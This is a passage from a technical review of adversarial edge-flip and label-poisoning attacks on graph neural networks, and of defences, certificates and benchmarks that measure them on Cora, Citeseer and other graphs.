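The comparison with DICE supports this. Every change DICE makes weakens homophily, yet it did far less damage than Meta-Self with the same budget.

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added edges with ordinary ones on three measures: how far apart the two nodes were before the attack linked them, how many of the graph's shortest paths run through the edge, and how many links its endpoints have. None of these measures clearly separated the two groups, though the attack tended slightly to link nodes that were far apart and had few links. The tendency to choose nodes with few links fits the GCN's mixing weights, which are larger for such neighbours.

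The position of the changed edges relative to the labelled nodes explains more of the damage. In Yoon and colleagues' test on Citeseer, nearly every flip touched a labelled node, where it could disrupt training. With 10% of the nodes labelled, only about one in five randomly chosen pairs would include a labelled node, so DICE makes most of its changes where they hardly affect training. But a defender can't use this pattern alone to decide which edges to remove, because Citeseer's 211 labelled nodes together have roughly 750 genuine links, against some 180 changes.

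### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues studied targeted attacks and found a regularity that a defender can check without knowing any classes. It uses the Jaccard similarity of two papers:

J(u, v) = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one of them)

When Nettack attacked one Cora-ML paper by changing three links, it deleted a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. A simple gradient attack also gave its targets many more dissimilar neighbours. Such links work because a GCN averages whole rows of features, so one new neighbour can shift every entry in the average, while changing one word shifts only one entry.

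Wu and colleagues first tried letting the GCN learn a weight for every edge. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target node with a confidence of 0.998. On the same attacked graph, the GCN with learnable weights classified the node correctly with confidence 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges between papers that had no words in common.

That suggested a simpler defence, deleting every edge between nodes with a Jaccard similarity of zero before training. It takes one pass through the edges and added less than eight seconds to training on either citation graph. The table shows the percentage of 40 targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly. FGSM and JSMA are gradient attacks borrowed from image classification. IG-JSMA is Wu and colleagues' own attack, which averages the gradient over many edge strengths between 0 and 1 instead of using the gradient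 at one end.

| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, filtered | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| JSMA | 0 | 77.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 75 | 2.5 | 80 |

The filter barely changes accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. But none of the four attacks was designed with the filter in mind. An attacker who knows about it can link the target to papers from the wrong class that share one word with it, and the filter will keep those links. The filter also needs node features, so it can't protect a graph like PolBlogs, which has none.

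### Keeping the largest patterns in the graph

Entezari and colleagues (2020) based the defence in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* on the singular values of the adjacency matrix, which measure the size of its component patterns. They found that Nettack's flips mainly change the small singular values, according to the software library paper *DeepRobust* (2020). The defence therefore rebuilds the matrix from only its largest patterns, which gives a low-rank approximation, and trains the GCN on the result. Later papers call the defended model GCN-SVD or SVD-GCN.

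Suppose a graph has one hub with 100 neighbours and, elsewhere, some pairs of nodes linked only to each other. The hub and its neighbours give the adjacency matrix two singular values of 10, the square root of 100, and each pair gives it two singular values of 1. If the owner keeps only the components with the two largest singular values, the hub's links survive and the pairs' links vanish. A false link between two isolated nodes would also vanish. But a false link from an isolated node to the hub raises the two largest singular values to about 10.05 and keeps its full weight.

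As the same example suggests, the defence can hurt accuracy on an unattacked graph because it also erases genuine links between poorly connected nodes. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), which proposed a rival defence, found in its experiments that the low-rank model did not always perform well on clean data.

### GNNGuard's weights

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, kept the idea of comparing neighbours but moved it inside the model, where it applies at every layer. GNNGuard can be added to most graph neural networks. At each layer it computes the cosine similarity s(u, v) between the current vectors of every two linked nodes, and turns the similarities into weights:

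α(u, v) = s(u, v) / Σ s(u, k) × n/(n + 1), summed over the neighbours k of u

α(u, u) = 1/(n + 1)

where n is the number of neighbours whose similarity to u isn't zero. If u has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, then n is 2. Node u gives itself a weight of 0.33 and its neighbours weights of 0.44, 0.22 and 0. An ordinary GCN would look only at their link counts.

GNNGuard then prunes suspicious edges. An edge has two weights, because u and v divide their attention among different neighbours, and a small learned function turns these into a score. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the edge's weight drops to zero. Pruning many edges at once can destabilise training, so each layer also keeps part of the previous layer's weight:

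ω_new = β × ω_old + (1 − β) × α

with a learned β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, an edge that had a weight of 0.22 and is then pruned keeps 0.11 in that layer.

When node features are words, GNNGuard's first layer drops the edges that Wu and colleagues' filter removes, because two papers have zero cosine similarity exactly when they share no words. GNNGuard also reduces the influence of weakly similar neighbours. For heterophilous graphs, Zhang and Zitnik compare nodes' structural roles instead of their features.

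The GNNGuard paper tested five models on four datasets and compared GNNGuard with three other defences. The abstract gives GNNGuard's advantage as 15.3% on average, but the introduction gives 15.3% as the maximum.

### Attacks built for each defence

All these defences have a similar weakness in their evidence. Their designers studied the edges that existing attacks chose, built a defence around them, and mostly tested it on the same attacks. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* examined what happens when the attacker knows about the defence. It sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven for testing before running any experiments, usually the most cited in each category. They included the Jaccard filter, the low-rank model and GNNGuard. (The study left out adversarial training.)

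To design an adaptive attack, one made for a specific defence, the attacker has to find gradients that pass through the defence or work around it. For the Jaccard filter, the attacker can restrict the search to edges the filter keeps. A first working attack on this filter took about half an hour to develop.

The low-rank model took three days. Nettack wastes its budget there on edges that the approximation removes, and gradients through the approximation are very unstable. The solution was to approximate only the clean graph and treat the attacker's changes separately:

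approx(A + δA) ≈ approx(A) + δA × w

where δA contains the changes and w weights each one by how well it fits the graph's largest patterns. This formula gives usable gradients and steers the attack towards edges that will survive. The final test still used the complete defence. With 2% of Cora-ML's edges changed, the low-rank model's accuracy fell below 24%.

ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up version of the graph while it trains, was harder to attack because changes that fooled it often failed when it was retrained from a different random start. The attack trained several copies from different starts and picked one at random for each gradient step. For poisoning, it also began its search from changes that had already worked on an ordinary GCN.

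Many of the poisoning attacks used Meta-PGD, a new method that adjusts fractional edges as PGD does but follows meta-gradients. It was often stronger than the greedy attack from 2019.

### How much robustness remained

To compare defences across budgets, the study plotted each model's accuracy against the number of changed edges. For global attacks, it measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, stopping where the two meet because the network that ignores the edges is more accurate beyond that point. For attacks on single nodes, it used the whole area under the curve.

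Adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. About 60% of the measured robustness remained, but an undefended GCN also has some, so it is the more useful baseline. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. Two defences kept an advantage in some settings: GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and a model that replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median.

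The study tuned the defences' settings for robustness before the final tests, which was fair to them. It also tuned the GCN, which made the baseline harder to beat. The main tests used only Cora-ML and Citeseer, and the defences ranked differently on the two datasets.

The adaptive attacks also changed different edges. Against the low-rank model, links to well-connected nodes worked especially well, as in the hub example. Deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the median-based model. In GNNGuard's case, this is probably because it can give a false neighbour a low weight but can't restore a deleted link.

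These results make it harder to find a general signature of harmful edges. Meta-Self tends to add edges, and Nettack tends to connect dissimilar nodes, partly because of the model they attack. When the owner changes the model, other edges become more harmful, and a filter built on the old pattern can miss them. The researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that passing it isn't enough. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack designed for a different model.

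### What a certificate proves

Even a failed adaptive attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction.

Suppose a model classifies 100 test nodes correctly. If an attack fools it on 40 of them and a certificate proves that 35 others are robust, then between 35 and 60 are robust. The remaining 25 are undecided because a better attack might fool the model on them, or a better proof might cover them. An exact certificate would determine whether each one is robust.

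Certificates against poisoning are harder to obtain than certificates against evasion, because the proof has to cover every model that training could produce. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this for attackers who change training labels. Their method, LabelCert, applies to infinitely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description. With two classes, written +1 and −1, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier:

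p(t) = Σ y(i) α(i) Q(t, i), summed over the labelled nodes i

The sign of p(t) gives the predicted class of node t. Q(t, i), the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on node i affects the prediction for t. The kernel depends on the graph and the features but not on the labels y. Training sets only the numbers α.

The inner level of the poisoning problem then becomes a set of equations that the right α must satisfy. LabelCert adds these equations to the attacker's problem and rewrites the result as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver then finds the worst set of label flips. If that set can't change the sign of p(t), the prediction is certain to stay the same.

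Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on the two largest classes of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes. The table shows the percentage of 50 test predictions, correct or not, that are guaranteed to stay the same when the attacker must choose one set of label flips for all 50.

| Labels flipped | GCN | Network without edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 86.4 | 66.0 |
| 2 of 20 | 55.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 of 20 | 46.8 | 40.0 |

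The edges that make a GCN vulnerable to structural attacks thus helped it resist false labels. The guarantees also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. An attacker with four flips could change any prediction by choosing which labels to flip separately for each test node, but more than 40% of predictions were still safe when one set of flips had to be used for all test nodes.

LabelCert needs three yes-or-no variables for each labelled node, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In practice, LabelCert can handle graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, with at most 100 to 200 labelled nodes.

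*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies similar mathematics to changes in node features. Features do affect Q, so the paper's method, QPCert, uses upper and lower bounds on each entry of Q. Its guarantees are valid but not exact, and they loosen as the permitted changes grow. QPCert also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters the test node as well. Neither method covers edge flips, and for a network of finite width, both methods' guarantees hold only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough.

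### Guarantees against edge flips

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant guarantee against the meta-gradient attack. It adapts a method from image classification, in which the edges are divided into k groups, a separate model is trained on each group, and the models vote. The features of an edge's two endpoints determine its group, so adding or deleting one edge never moves another to a different group. Each addition or deletion therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

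If n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, the prediction survives any number of flips up to

r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

rounded down, provided that ties go to the original winner. With 500 votes against 180, the attacker would need more than 160 flips. The proof needs no assumption about how the attacker chooses them or what kind of models vote, only that training on the same data always gives the same model.

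Guaranteeing a prediction against many edge flips requires many models, which leaves each one with very few edges. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 800 models gives each about 10 edges for 2,810 papers. A GCN trained on so few edges does no better than a network that ignores edges, which edge flips cannot affect.

The 2026 method, ST-GPA, uses self-training to make up for the small share of the data each model receives. Each model first predicts the classes from its own share. ST-GPA then adds artificial edges between the nodes that the model most confidently places in the same class, up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had, and trains a second model on the result. To defend against label poisoning, it divides the labels instead and adds predicted ones.

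With these additions, the voting models reached around 76% accuracy before any attack in the edge-flip tests. A network that ignores the edges reached 74.0% on Cora-ML and 73.1% on Pubmed. The guarantee holds, but it covers models that use very few of the original edges, and the gain over ignoring the graph seems small.

Attacks of the usual size are also hard to guarantee against. The standard test of the meta-gradient attack changes 5% of Cora-ML's edges, which takes 399 flips. With 800 models, a guarantee against that many flips requires at least 799 of them to agree.

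The table summarises what the three methods cover.

| Method | Changes covered | Models covered | Graphs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPCert | Small changes to features | Very wide graph neural networks | Cora-ML and a two-class part of Wiki-CS |
| LabelCert | Label flips | Very wide graph neural networks | Up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer |
| ST-GPA, labels | Label flips | A vote among many models of any type | Up to 169,343 nodes |
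| ST-GPA, edges | Added and deleted edges | A vote among many models of any type | Up to Pubmed's 19,717 nodes |

None of these defences gives an ordinary GCN, trained once on the whole graph, a guarantee against edge flips. ST-GPA can also cover changes to labels and edges together, but on the smaller citation graphs doing so limits it to about 10 models and gives almost no protection against even one change. It assumes that the features are intact, and its artificial edges depend on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges did this and worked well when more than 70% did.

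The voting models may be much more robust than guaranteed. Gosch and colleagues attacked 800 of them with changes that Meta-PGD had computed for a single GCN, and accuracy barely fell. But that attack did not account for the division into groups, and they know of no established way to differentiate through the division and the training of so many models.

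## How strong the attacks look when tested under common conditions

Most attack papers used their own targets, budgets and victim models, so their success rates are hard to compare. In 2018, Nettack caused a retrained GCN to misclassify 99% of its targets on Cora-ML. In a May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack on the similar Cora graph with five flips per target, and a retrained GCN misclassified 63% of the targets. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the design of the two tests.

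The benchmark took more than 453,000 training runs, about 78% of them to tune the models. It compares Nettack, GOttack, SGA, PGD, PR-BCD and FGA, which repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient. Ngo and colleagues also added a baseline that takes little compute. On each graph they usually made five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for tuning, and repeated every attack three times per split. Each run targeted 50 nodes that the victim had classified correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten random nodes. The attacker could make one to five flips.

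Of the three founding attacks, the benchmark includes only Nettack. All the attacks it tests target single nodes, so it does not retest meta-gradient poisoning. Peng and Xu tested the meta-gradient attack the same year, but as a baseline for their own attack.

### Small gaps on citation graphs

The table shows the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified after retraining on the altered graph.

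| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | Citeseer, 1 flip | Citeseer, 5 flips | Pubmed, 1 flip | Pubmed, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.5 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 | 9.7 | 23.2 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| Nettack | 33.5 | 63.1 | 36.4 | 63.3 | 34.1 | 58.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 45.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
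| SGA | 29.3 | 63.7 | 25.2 | 60.3 | 34.1 | 54.4 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 63.2 | 34.3 | 62.0 | 35.6 | 59.2 |

With five flips on Cora, the results of five of the attacks are within about two points of each other, and each attack's result varied by three to five points between runs, so the choice among these attacks hardly matters against a GCN.

The choice of attack matters more when the victim is a different kind of model. Ngo and colleagues also attacked GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combine neighbours in other ways. With two flips on Cora, Nettack made a fixed GraphSAGE model misclassify 41.9% of the targets, compared with 35.5% for the next best attack. Over all four victims and both settings, Nettack's average rank on the citation graphs was 1.64 out of seven.

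Ngo and colleagues report that Nettack was the strongest evasion attack in 36 of 48 cases with two to five flips. That count seems slightly too high. Their appendix lists 12 wins for Nettack on Cora, 13 on Citeseer and 11 on Pubmed, which also add up to 36, but out of 60 cases that include single flips. At least one of those wins came with a single flip, so Nettack can have won at most 35 of the 48 cases.

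With one flip, PR-BCD won most often, in 4 of 12 evasion cases. It also led only with one flip in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' comparison. Testing only one budget could therefore make PR-BCD look like the strongest attack or not, depending on the budget.

GOttack's average rank works out at about 3.4. Four of the benchmark's five authors had also developed GOttack, so they had no obvious reason to favour Nettack. GOttack was faster, though, taking 8 seconds to make one flip for each of 50 targets on Cora and 154 seconds on Pubmed, compared with 20 and 424 seconds for Nettack.

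### Tuning the victim

Many attack papers use one fixed set of training settings for the victim model. A company would normally try several and keep the most accurate model, so Ngo and colleagues did the same, trying 2,187 combinations for the GCN on each split. They tuned on clean data only, so the tuning did not specifically select for robustness.

Tuning the victim model instead of using fixed settings changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 19 in single cases. Attacks generally succeeded more often against tuned victims on Cora and Citeseer, but less often against a tuned GraphSAGE on Pubmed. SGA's success rate against a retrained GIN differed by about 15 points on average with and without tuning. Differences this large exceed most of the gaps between attacks in the table above, so a new attack can appear to beat an old one only because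 its designers trained the victim differently.

### Squirrel and Chameleon

Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages, and both are much denser than the citation graphs. A page in Squirrel has more than 80 links on average.

Nettack almost completely failed on Squirrel. With one flip per target, it made a fixed GCN misclassify 1.87% of the targets, while FGA reached 62.4% and PR-BCD 69.9%. With five flips per target, Nettack still reached only 2.1%.

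The average ranks in the benchmark's main text understate how badly Nettack did. The last column below averages the ranks in the detailed results for undefended models.

| Attack | Citation graphs | Heterophilous graphs, main text | Heterophilous graphs, detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 | 6.98 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| Baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 | 3.14 |

Ngo and colleagues do not isolate the cause of Nettack's failure. Its linear surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because SGA plans its flips on a similar surrogate and still reached 52% on Squirrel with one flip. Nettack may do badly because it chooses new neighbours with few links, which have the most influence in its surrogate. GOttack, which uses Nettack's loss on a shortlist of nodes, also did badly, at 13.3%, while the baseline, which links its targets to well-connected nodes, reached 64.5% with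 two flips. The tuned GCN may also have differed from the surrogate more than a standard GCN would, because it could combine its neighbours by sum, mean or maximum.

Averaged over all the attacks and undefended models, one flip fooled the model on 34.0% of targets in the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% in the citation graphs. With five flips, the rate was higher in the citation graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% in the heterophilous graphs. A ranking of datasets by vulnerability therefore also depends on the number of flips allowed.

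### Defended models and a nearly random attack

GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of dissimilar neighbours, had the lowest error of any defence on the citation graphs. With one flip, the attacks fooled it on an average of 5.0% of targets when it was fixed and 5.9% when it was retrained. With five flips, they fooled it on an average of 17.6% across both settings. On Cora, one flip by Nettack fooled a fixed GCN on 29.6% of targets and a fixed GNNGuard on 6.8%.

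These scores are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Ngo and colleagues included only one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD aimed directly at the defended model, and it made little difference. The earlier study of adaptive attacks found that designing an attack around a defence can take days of work, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence would withstand a determined attacker.

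The measure also favours defences that ignore the graph, because it counts how many initially correct predictions change, and edge flips can't change the predictions of a model that uses no edges. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge and scored 0%, the best possible result, against every attack at every budget. The low error rates of defended models on heterophilous graphs therefore don't show that those graphs are safer, unless the models are also accurate.

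Retraining also complicates the comparison. RUNG is a defence that reduces the weight of edges between nodes with very different features. After one flip by Nettack, it misclassified 0.27% of its targets on the Squirrel dataset without retraining and 6.53% with retraining. Some of that increase may be due to chance rather than the attack, because a new training run can change borderline predictions and a fifth of the targets were chosen for their small margins.

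The baseline, L¹D-RND, does surprisingly well against some defences. For each flip, it randomly chooses whether to add or delete an edge at the target, then draws a random sample of possible endpoints. When adding, it connects the target to the sampled node with the most edges. When deleting, it removes the edge to the node whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values. It uses no labels, surrogate model or queries, and processes 50 Cora targets in a fifth of a second.

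In a comparison of three defended models, Nettack was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion cases and 18 of 45 poisoning cases. It was strongest in 26 of 30 cases against GRAND, one of the few defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attacks, but came last every time against the Jaccard filter. Even so, it had the best average rank, 2.09, across all eight defences tested on the citation graphs.

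Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences may be too closely fitted to the flips that optimised attacks choose. This seems plausible for GRAND, but labels can still help an attacker. On an undefended GCN, the baseline, which doesn't use labels, did about half as much damage as the attacks that do (first table).

### Most attacks fail on OGB-Arxiv

OGB-Arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers, was the largest graph in the benchmark. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for a single flip, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. GOttack took about half as long, and SGA took half a second per target.

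SGA was the strongest of the three at every budget. It made a fixed GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets with one flip and 58.7% with five, while PR-BCD reached 23.3% and 39.3%. PR-BCD had beaten SGA on this graph in Geisler and colleagues' tests, but in the benchmark it had to choose its flips using a surrogate model. Against GraphSAGE, the baseline beat PR-BCD at most budgets. These results come from a single split, so they are less certain than those for the smaller graphs.

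### Why well-connected nodes seemed easy in 2018

The two main tests of Nettack appear to give conflicting results for nodes with many links. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues found that these nodes were almost as easy to attack as the rest. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly and the budget in each group.

| Links of the target | Budget | No attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
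| 1–5 | 3–7 | 87.8 | 0.3 |
| 6–10 | 8–12 | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| 11–20 | 13–22 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 21–100 | 23–102 | 100 | 3.6 |
| More than 100 | More than 102 | 100 | 5.0 |

In the 2026 benchmark, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets in the citation graphs. Nodes with few links were far more vulnerable. Averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, the error on Cora was 88% for nodes with one link, 61% with five, 31% with ten and 18% with fifteen.

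The budgets can explain the difference. The 2018 budget is the target's degree plus 2, so an attacker can give a target with d links d + 2 new neighbours. These outnumber the target and its original neighbours, d + 1 nodes in all, however well connected the target is. With five flips, the new neighbours make up half of the neighbourhood, counting the target itself, for a target with four links, but only 5 of 56 nodes, or 9%, for a target with fifty.

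The two results need not conflict, because a node with many links is hard to attack with a fixed number of flips but easy to attack when the number grows with its degree. Which budget is more realistic depends on what limits the attacker. An attacker who pays for each false link has a roughly fixed budget, while one who only has to avoid an unusual rate of change may be able to add more links to an account that already has many.

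The choice of targets matters for the same reason. The original selection for Nettack ignored degree, so it included few nodes with very many links. When Ngo and colleagues took degree into account, success rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average, with drops of about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. They write that earlier evaluations had missed the resistance of high-degree nodes, but Zügner and colleagues had scaled the budget with degree for this reason in 2018.

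### When enough flips change the right answer

If a few false links replace most of a node's neighbourhood, the model's new prediction may be the best one the data support. For this reason, Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion per node, but even one could make it unclear whether the model was wrong to change its prediction. In one of their examples, the attack removed a target's link to a large community of its own class, and they considered the GCN's resulting mistake reasonable.

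Real graphs have no rule for deciding when the right answer has changed, so *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic graphs, whose exact rules were known. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class were linked with probability 0.63% and two of different classes with probability 0.15%, which gives about as many links per node as in Cora. The features were random numbers whose averages differed between the classes by K standard deviations, so a larger K made the features more informative.

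They used these rules to compute each node's most likely class before and after an attack. They then linked each target to nodes of the other class and counted how often its most likely class changed. The percentages below also include the accuracy of the best possible classifier with and without the edges.

| K | Best accuracy without edges | Best accuracy with edges | Class changed by 1 flip | By 3 flips | By degree plus 2 |
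|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

These numbers follow from the rules of the graph. A link to a node of class A makes class A more likely by a factor of 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. On a logarithmic scale, where independent evidence adds up, each link adds ln 4.2, or about 1.44. The features contribute K²/2 on average. At K = 1 that is 0.5, about a third of a link, so the most likely class is close to a majority vote among the neighbours, and d + 2 false links nearly always decide the vote. At K = 5 the features contribute 12.5, nearly as much as nine links, and usually outweigh the false ones.

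With Nettack's budget of degree plus 2, an attack on such a graph would often change the right answer when K is 1 or 2, which makes the near-total success of 2018 harder to interpret. The benchmark's highest error rates are also harder to interpret, because they come from five flips on nodes with one or two links, which is more than the 2018 budget allowed. Results for single flips are more convincing. At K = 1, about 91% of nodes keep their most likely class after one false link, so a successful attack on most of them would cause a real error. However, the benchmark's targets include many weakly connected and borderline nodes, so subtracting 9% from its success rates would not reliably correct them.

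How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A fake citation doesn't change a paper's topic, and a fraudster who adds respectable contacts is still a fraudster, so an attack that gets either one misclassified does real harm. But if even the best possible classifier would make the same mistake, the fault is in the data, and a better model can't fix it.

Gosch and colleagues also found the opposite problem, which they call over-robustness: a model keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. They measured it as

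1 − (flips withstood while the class stays the same) / (all flips withstood)

with both quantities taken relative to each node's degree and averaged over nodes. For a GCN at K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the target's degree, the result was 30.3% when the attack linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. It was 11.4% against Nettack. A model that ignores edges withstands every flip, so it looks perfectly robust even when it should have changed its answer. Some of the robustness reported for defences may be of this kind.

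The same graphs also contained genuine adversarial examples, in which the model's prediction changed although the most likely class did not. Gosch and colleagues found that taking changes of class into account did not affect the ranking of models when the attack was strong, but could change it considerably when the attack was weak.

### What a defender would notice

Nettack's degree test depends only on how many links each node has. Suppose a graph has edges a–b and c–d, and the attacker replaces them with a–d and c–b. All four nodes keep the same number of links, so the test statistic stays at zero. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker could rewire an entire graph with such swaps and leave its degree distribution unchanged. An attack on a single target can nearly preserve the distribution by deleting one of the target's links for every link it adds.

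A defender can check much more than node degrees. Wu and colleagues' word filter, for example, finds many of the links that Nettack adds. Passing the degree test therefore shows only that an attack has avoided leaving one fairly weak kind of trace.

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines how easily an attacker can get around measures of how noticeable an attack is. An adaptive attacker tries to lower the GCN's accuracy while keeping the measured change small. The paper's proposed measure, HideNSeek, was harder to get around than the existing ones. On the LastFM-Asia graph, it was 85% less bypassable than the second-best measure, DegreeKS, which compares degree distributions. DegreeKS is not the test used in Nettack, but neither can detect swaps that preserve every node's degree.
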